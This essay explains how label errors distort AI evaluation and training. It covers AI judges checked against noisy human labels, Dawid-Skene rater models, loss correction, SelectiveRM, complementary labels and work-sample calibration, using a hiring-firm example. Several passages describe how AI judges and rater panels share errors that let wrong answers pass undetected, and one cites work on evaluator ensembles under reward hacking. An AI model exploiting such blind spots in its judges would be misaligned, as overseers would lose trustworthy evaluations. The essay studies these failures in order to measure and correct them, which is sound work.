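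A model could also score badly because it was right and the experts were wrong. If a model with excellent judgment scored below 50 percent, most of the labels would have to be wrong, and the researchers, who agreed with the labels 77 percent of the time, would have to share many of the same errors. That seems unlikely, but the test can't rule it out. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimates that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little for a considered opinion. In 23 percent of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analyzed, researchers had different expectations about facts that nobody yet knows, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and 17 percent from one researcher misreading the proposal.

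### Checking AI judges against human labels

When developers use an AI model as a judge of another model's answers, they can correct for the judge's mistakes if they know its sensitivity *s*, the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate *α*, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge accepts a share *q* of all answers, the true share of right answers is

*θ* = (*q* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

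The difference *s* − *α* measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. A judge can have high overall accuracy even when this difference is small. If a model gets 80 percent of questions right, a judge that accepts every answer is 80 percent accurate but provides no information about which answers are right.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. They asked whether measuring a judge's error rates takes fewer human labels than having people check a random sample of answers directly. Even under ideal conditions, using a judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84 percent accurate when it judged GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels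 as checking directly.

Those experiments treat the answer key as correct. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues examine what happens when developers measure the judge's error rates with human labels that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of answers right. The judge accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, and people mislabel 10 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. If the human errors are unrelated to the judge's, the judge accepts 92 percent of the answers that people label right and 43 percent of those they label wrong. The gap between the two acceptance rates is then measured as 49 points instead of 65, so the judge looks worse than it is.

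Developers who put the measured rates into the formula get a wrong result, and the error changes with the model they are testing:

| True share of right answers | Estimate from the measured rates |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 93% |

In this example, the models stay in the correct order, but the differences between them look too large. Having the judge mark more answers would only make these wrong estimates more precise.

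Choi and colleagues show how to recover the judge's true error rates if developers know the people's error rates. In the example, people call 66 percent of answers right. Of all answers, 60.75 percent are ones that both the judge and the people accept, and 14.75 percent are ones that only the judge accepts. If *u* is the share of all answers that are right and accepted by the judge, and *v* is the share that are wrong and accepted by the judge, then

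0.9*u* + 0.1*v* = 0.6075

0.1*u* + 0.9*v* = 0.1475

The solution is *u* = 0.665 and *v* = 0.09. The true share of right answers is (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70, so the judge's sensitivity is 0.665/0.70 = 0.95 and its false-positive rate is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30.

This works only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the people's, both among right answers and among wrong ones. They may well be related, since a confident, fluent wrong answer can fool both the judge and the people. A judge that copied every human label would seem to make no mistakes, although it would accept 10 percent of wrong answers and reject 10 percent of right ones. The equations would then give a negative false-positive rate, so the developers could at least tell that something was wrong. If the judge shared only some of the people's errors, the results could be wrong but look plausible.

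## Which label errors can be corrected

Suppose a firm's supervisors give one group of workers an average rating of 3.5 and another group 3.2. The second group's work may merit a 3.2, or it may merit a 3.5 and supervisors rate it 0.3 points too low. The personnel database would be identical in both cases, so no algorithm that uses only the database can tell them apart, however many workers the database covers.

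In the notation for labels, for any amount *h*,

*L* = *T* + *S* + *R* = (*T* + *h*) + (*S* − *h*) + *R*

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version for panels of AI judges, in which *h* can differ from one answer to the next. If every judge's error shifts by the same *h*, the scores and the disagreements between judges stay the same, so adding judges doesn't help.

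People usually choose between the two worlds by assumption. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) describes one common assumption as "what you see is what you get", meaning that the recorded values essentially match the real ones. Another is that the groups are equal in whatever the decision is about. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that in practice we do not know whether the groups are equal, because the real quantity is typically unmeasurable. A firm that trains on raw ratings makes the first assumption, and a firm that adds 0.3 to every rating in the second group makes the second. If the second group's work merits a 3.4, both firms are wrong, because the raw ratings are 0.2 too low and the adjusted ones 0.1 too high.

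As Guerdan and colleagues note, developers cannot learn from past data how a label relates to a target that nobody recorded. Every correction therefore needs something more than one label per case:

| What developers have | Error it can reduce | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several people's labels for each case | Random error, and the effect of less accurate raters | Bias that the raters share |
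| The rate of each kind of mistake | Distortion from mistakes that depend only on the true label | Mistakes that vary with the case, unless the rates do too |
| An assumption that similar cases deserve similar labels | Isolated mistakes | Mistakes that follow a pattern |
| A better measure for a sample of cases | Systematic error, including shared bias | Random error, and any bias in the better measure |
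| Specialists who can rule out wrong answers | Mistakes by people judging outside their field | The specialists' own mistakes |
| A new question or scale | Error that the old form caused | Error in existing labels, and bias that the new form still allows |

### Several labels for each case

Averaging several supervisors' ratings reduces random error but gives a careless supervisor as much weight as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene method also estimates how accurate each rater is. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces it to the problem of working out patients' true responses from recorded answers. It has four steps:

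1. Take the majority vote on each case as a provisional true label.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional ones to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for each case.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting each case in proportion to those probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

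If the labels are "good" and "poor", step 3 multiplies the overall share of good workers by each rater's probability of giving a good worker the label they gave this worker. It does the same for poor workers, then scales the two results so they add up to 1.

Suppose supervisors A, B and C each label the same 100 workers, half of whom are good. A is right about 90 of them, B about 80 and C about 60. Their mistakes are independent and equally common for good and poor workers. On average, all three will agree about 44 workers, while A will be the odd one out for 12, B for 14 and C for 30. The firm knows only who agreed with whom, but the method can recover the supervisors' accuracy from that:

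| Supervisor | Agreement with majority | Estimate after one more round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| B | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 63% | 60% |

The final estimates change the labels of the 12 workers about whom A disagrees with both colleagues. The odds that A is right about a worker are 9 to 1, while B's are 4 to 1 and C's are 1.5 to 1. B and C's combined odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, so A is right with probability 9/(9 + 6), or 60 percent, and the method uses A's label instead of the majority's. In this example, the number of correct labels rises only from about 88 to 90.

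Now suppose B and C both judge people by how confident they seem. Their labels match for every worker and are wrong for 30. A is still right about 90, and A's errors are independent of theirs. All three then agree about 66 workers, and A disagrees with B and C about the other 34. The method estimates that B and C are 100 percent accurate and that A is only 66 percent accurate. Its final labels are B's and C's, which are 70 percent correct, although A was right about 27 of the 34 disputed workers.

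The method fails because it assumes that raters' answers are independent once the true label is given. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters when two AI judges check claims. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

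*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two judges each accept 20 percent of false claims, the share that both accept is 4 percent when their errors are independent and 12 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any correct labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they share at least one error. In the worst of their comparisons, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11 percent were false. But this check can't detect consistent errors, such as when a judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, or when a supervisor always ranks night workers below day workers.

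Two raters can be enough to estimate error rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves this for cases that fall into two groups with different shares of true positives, provided the raters err independently and each rater's error rates are the same in both groups. For each group, developers can observe how often each rater answers yes and how often both do. This gives six numbers to solve for six unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the share of true positives in each group. Because all six numbers are needed for the estimates, they can't also be used to test the assumptions, which fail if a rater is harsher on one group.

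Developers who suspect a shared bias can at least avoid false confidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, studied a platform that keeps asking new judges whether an existing label is right. If the judges share a strong enough bias toward a wrong label, a program that treats their answers as independent becomes ever more certain that the label is correct. Yang and colleagues' program also tracks the probability of a shared bias. Suppose it starts with a 70 percent chance that the label is right and a 20 percent chance that judges are biased toward it. Suppose also that biased judges approve a wrong label exactly as often as unbiased judges approve a right one. With unlimited checks, its confidence settles at

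(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

To get further, the program needs a source that the bias affects differently, such as someone who labels the case afresh. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking how bias and correctness were linked cut the combined cost of checking and mistakes by an average of 4.65 percent. The program's users have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of judge, and firms usually lack this information.

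### Known error rates

If the firm knows how often supervisors make each mistake, it can adjust training to cancel the mistakes on average. Let *a* again be the share of good workers marked poor and *b* the share of poor workers marked good. Training normally penalizes a prediction by a loss, which is *ℓ*(good) if the label is good and *ℓ*(poor) if it is poor. Natarajan and colleagues' correction replaces these with

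label good: [(1 − *b*) *ℓ*(good) − *a* *ℓ*(poor)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

label poor: [(1 − *a*) *ℓ*(poor) − *b* *ℓ*(good)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The strict supervisors mark 40 percent of good workers poor and 5 percent of poor workers good. If the model gives a worker a 0.70 chance of being good, and the loss is the squared error, then *ℓ*(good) is 0.3² = 0.09 and *ℓ*(poor) is 0.7² = 0.49. The corrected losses are −0.201 for a good label and 0.526 for a poor one. A worker who really is good gets a good label 60 percent of the time and a poor one 40 percent, so the average corrected loss is 0.6 × (−0.201) + 0.4 × 0.526 = 0.09, the same as the original loss with a correct label.

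The corrected losses are more extreme than the ordinary ones, so the firm needs more data, especially as *a* + *b* approaches 1. A less extreme method keeps the ordinary loss and converts the model's prediction *q* into *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q* before comparing it with the label. The firm then uses *q* itself to choose applicants.

Both methods remove the systematic error from one-sided mistakes, but only if the error rates they use are right for every group. Suppose half the workers in each of two groups are good. Supervisors mark 10 percent of the good workers in the first group as poor and 40 percent in the second, and never mark a poor worker as good. The share of workers recorded as good is then 45 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second. If the firm corrects both figures with the average error rate of 25 percent, it gets 0.45/0.75 = 60 percent and 0.30/0.75 = 40 percent.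 With separate rates, it gets the correct 50 percent for both (0.45/0.90 and 0.30/0.60). But to use separate rates, the firm must already know how biased its supervisors are.

### Labels that look out of place

Some methods look for labels that conflict with those of similar cases. Pan and colleagues propose one called SelectiveRM for training reward models. It first uses a language model to turn each request and answer into a list of numbers, *z*, so that similar texts have similar lists. It then calculates the cost of matching the recorded label *r* of example *i* with the reward model's prediction *r̂* for example *j*:

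cost = ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² + *ℓ*(*r*ᵢ, *r̂*ⱼ)

A label and a prediction match well if their texts are similar and the label is close to the prediction. Optimal transport, a standard technique, finds the best overall matching between labels and predictions. SelectiveRM requires only a set share of the labels to be matched, about 80 percent if developers expect 20 percent to be wrong. The unmatched labels don't affect that round of training.

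In Pan and colleagues' tests with flipped training labels, these were the squared errors on unflipped test labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss correction | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.057 |

The best competing method came within 0.005 on every dataset. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, and had another language model judge the answers for safety. One model scored 0.745 on one safety test, up from 0.727 with ordinary training, and 0.268 on another, up from 0.217. These results show that the method can cope with labels that researchers have flipped, but not that it can distinguish a mistake from an unusual opinion.

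Huang and colleagues use several people's votes on each pair of answers instead. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimization, starts with the Dawid-Skene steps, allowing for ties. It drops the pairs that it infers are ties, then gives the rest more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. If *P* is the share of the reliability-weighted vote for one answer, agreement is measured as

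*s* = 1 + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*)

With equally reliable annotators, *s* is 1 for a 5–0 vote and about 0.03 for a 3–2 vote. The formula (tanh(*s*/*λ*) + 1)/2 converts these values to weights of 0.88 and 0.51 when *λ* is 1, so a pair with a 3–2 vote still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, two language models and three training procedures. For Llama-3-8B trained with direct preference optimization on the MultiPref dataset, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6 to 38.3 percent and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Removing the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about brought smaller gains, to 36.1 and 45.2 percent. Across all 12 combinations, the method improved the adjusted AlpacaEval rate, but Arena-Hard results fell slightly in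 two. Most of the method's benefit came from the estimated preferences rather than the weights.

Much of what the method removes is disagreement. It classed 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple voting. On the other dataset, HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12 to 32 percent. Huang and colleagues regard these pairs as ambiguous and noisy, but some could reflect clear and opposite preferences between two groups of people.

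Dawid-Skene can treat a minority even worse than a majority vote does. Suppose ten annotators compare pairs of answers, each with one blunt answer and one warm one. Six always prefer the blunt answer and four always prefer the warm one. The method estimates that the six are always right and the four always wrong, so it counts a vote from one of the four as evidence for the answer that person rejected. SelectiveRM has a similar weakness. If 20 percent of a chatbot's users want to hear about financial aid and the developers set SelectiveRM to discard the 20 percent of labels that fit worst, it may discard exactly those users' labels. Neither study tested whether its method preserved minority preferences.

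Filtering out inconsistent verdicts also misses many errors. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 1,213 of 2,014 wrong verdicts by AI judges (60 percent) were highly consistent, so this filter would have kept them. Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign, because inconsistent verdicts were far more likely to be wrong.

### A better measure on a sample

The firm can estimate supervisors' bias directly if it has a better measure of performance for some of its workers. It could give randomly chosen workers from each group a work sample test, a standard task that resembles the job, and score the results on the same scale as the ratings. It would then subtract each worker's test score from the supervisor's rating. If the average difference is 0 in the first group and −0.3 in the second, supervisors rate the second group 0.3 points too low relative to the first.

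The cost depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group, and the firm tests *n* people per group, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6²/*n*). At an assumed $200 per test, the firm would face these choices:

| People tested per group | Total cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $20,000 | 0.24 |
| 100 | $40,000 | 0.17 |
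| 400 | $160,000 | 0.08 |

Fifty people per group would probably be enough to detect a bias of 0.3, but not to measure it well. The firm can apply the estimated correction to all its past ratings, including those of people it didn't test. Random error in the ratings remains, but a model can average it out. For yes/no labels, the firm can use the same kind of sample to estimate the error rates used in loss correction.

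The firm has to select the workers it tests at random within each group. If it tests only workers who complained about their ratings, it will probably overestimate the bias. A work sample also measures what people can do in an hour rather than what they do all year. This distorts the comparison only if the gap between hourly and yearly performance is larger in one group than in another.

A correction estimated from checked cases works only to the extent that the unchecked cases have the same bias. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied AI programs that simulate people's answers to surveys, and found that 58 percent of the variance in their errors was common to all the programs. The researchers estimated each question's error in some countries and used it to correct the simulated answers in others. This cut the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. The error fell by 0.123 for the third of questions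 whose errors were most similar across countries, but by only 0.019 for the third whose errors were least similar.

Some firms have no clearly better measure, but have several imperfect ones. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one of them and testing it on the others. The hiring firm could train on ratings, then check whether the applicants the model scores highest also stay longer and make fewer costly mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend sensitivity analysis, which means working out how large an error would have to be to change a conclusion. If an applicant from the first group leads one from the second by 0.1 points, correcting a bias of more than 0.1 points against the second group would reverse their order. This analysis takes almost no effort, but it shows only how large the bias would have to be to matter, not how large it is.

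### When the better measure is also a judgment

For many jobs, the only check is a review by experts, who can also be biased. If the experts also score the second group 0.2 points too low, comparing ratings with reviews will reveal only 0.1 points of the supervisors' 0.3-point bias. If the experts share the whole bias, the ratings will look fair. The firm can reduce this risk by having the experts judge the work itself, such as reports or code, without seeing the worker's name or past ratings.

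Random error in the expert reviews only widens the margin of error when the firm compares group averages, but it does more harm when developers want to know how much error a panel of raters shares. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the better measure, here the expert reviews, looks exactly like error shared by all the raters. If the raters' shared error has a variance of 0.10 and the reviews have an error variance of 0.05, the shared error will seem to have a variance of 0.15.

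A second independent review solves this. If a rating is *T* + *E*, where *E* is its total error, and the two reviews are *T* + *η*₁ and *T* + *η*₂, then subtracting each review from the rating leaves *E* − *η*₁ and *E* − *η*₂. When the three errors are unrelated, the covariance of these two differences is the variance of *E*. Two experts with the same training may make related errors, so Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

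### Specialists who can rule out answers

Some questions are too hard for any one person to answer, but specialists may still be able to rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments, called complementary labels, to estimate how often an AI model is right.

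Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the developers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no rules out one answer. A model that gets the question wrong has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, so the chance that it chose the one the specialist ruled out is 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of these questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out answer, its accuracy is

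*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90 percent of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 percent.

A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one. It takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 labels for four options and 70 percent accuracy, but 71 for 16 options and 20 percent accuracy.

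On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, a model's accuracy was 78.0 percent when scored against the full answer key. Yin and colleagues estimated it at 75.7 percent from complementary labels alone, and at 78.0 percent when they combined complementary labels with 300 ordinary ones. On GPQA, a smaller set of hard science questions, accuracy against the key was 59.5 percent, and the two estimates were 63.7 and 65.1 percent. The researchers generated all the complementary labels from answer keys instead of asking specialists, so these results test the arithmetic but not how accurately specialists would label the questions.

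Real specialists would sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of the ruled-out answers are correct, and the model is right 70 percent of the time on questions with four options. It will then choose the ruled-out answer in 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 11.2 percent of cases, and the estimated accuracy will be 66.4 percent. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options and one right answer, so it doesn't work for ratings of tone or taste.

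### Changing the question or the scale

Developers can also try to prevent label errors. The multinational whose managers anchored on old scores could hide those scores until the managers submit new ones. A developer that wants informative answers can ask raters which answer is more informative instead of which is more helpful. It can ask about harm separately, so that the labels no longer mix two standards. A firm can also collect ratings solely for training, with no effect on anyone's pay, which removes one motive for leniency.

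Each of these changes addresses one known cause and leaves the others in place. A manager who cannot look up last year's score may still have the bias that produced it. Switching to fewer options, as the home-services platform did with thumbs up and thumbs down, also discards information about real differences. A new form doesn't correct the ratings already in the database, so a firm that wants several years of better labels has to wait years to collect them.

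The firm can test a new form by giving it to a random half of its supervisors. If the gap between the two groups of workers is 0.3 points on the old form and 0.1 on the new one, the form affects the gap. Work samples from some of the same workers could then show whether the new form removed a bias or hid a real difference.
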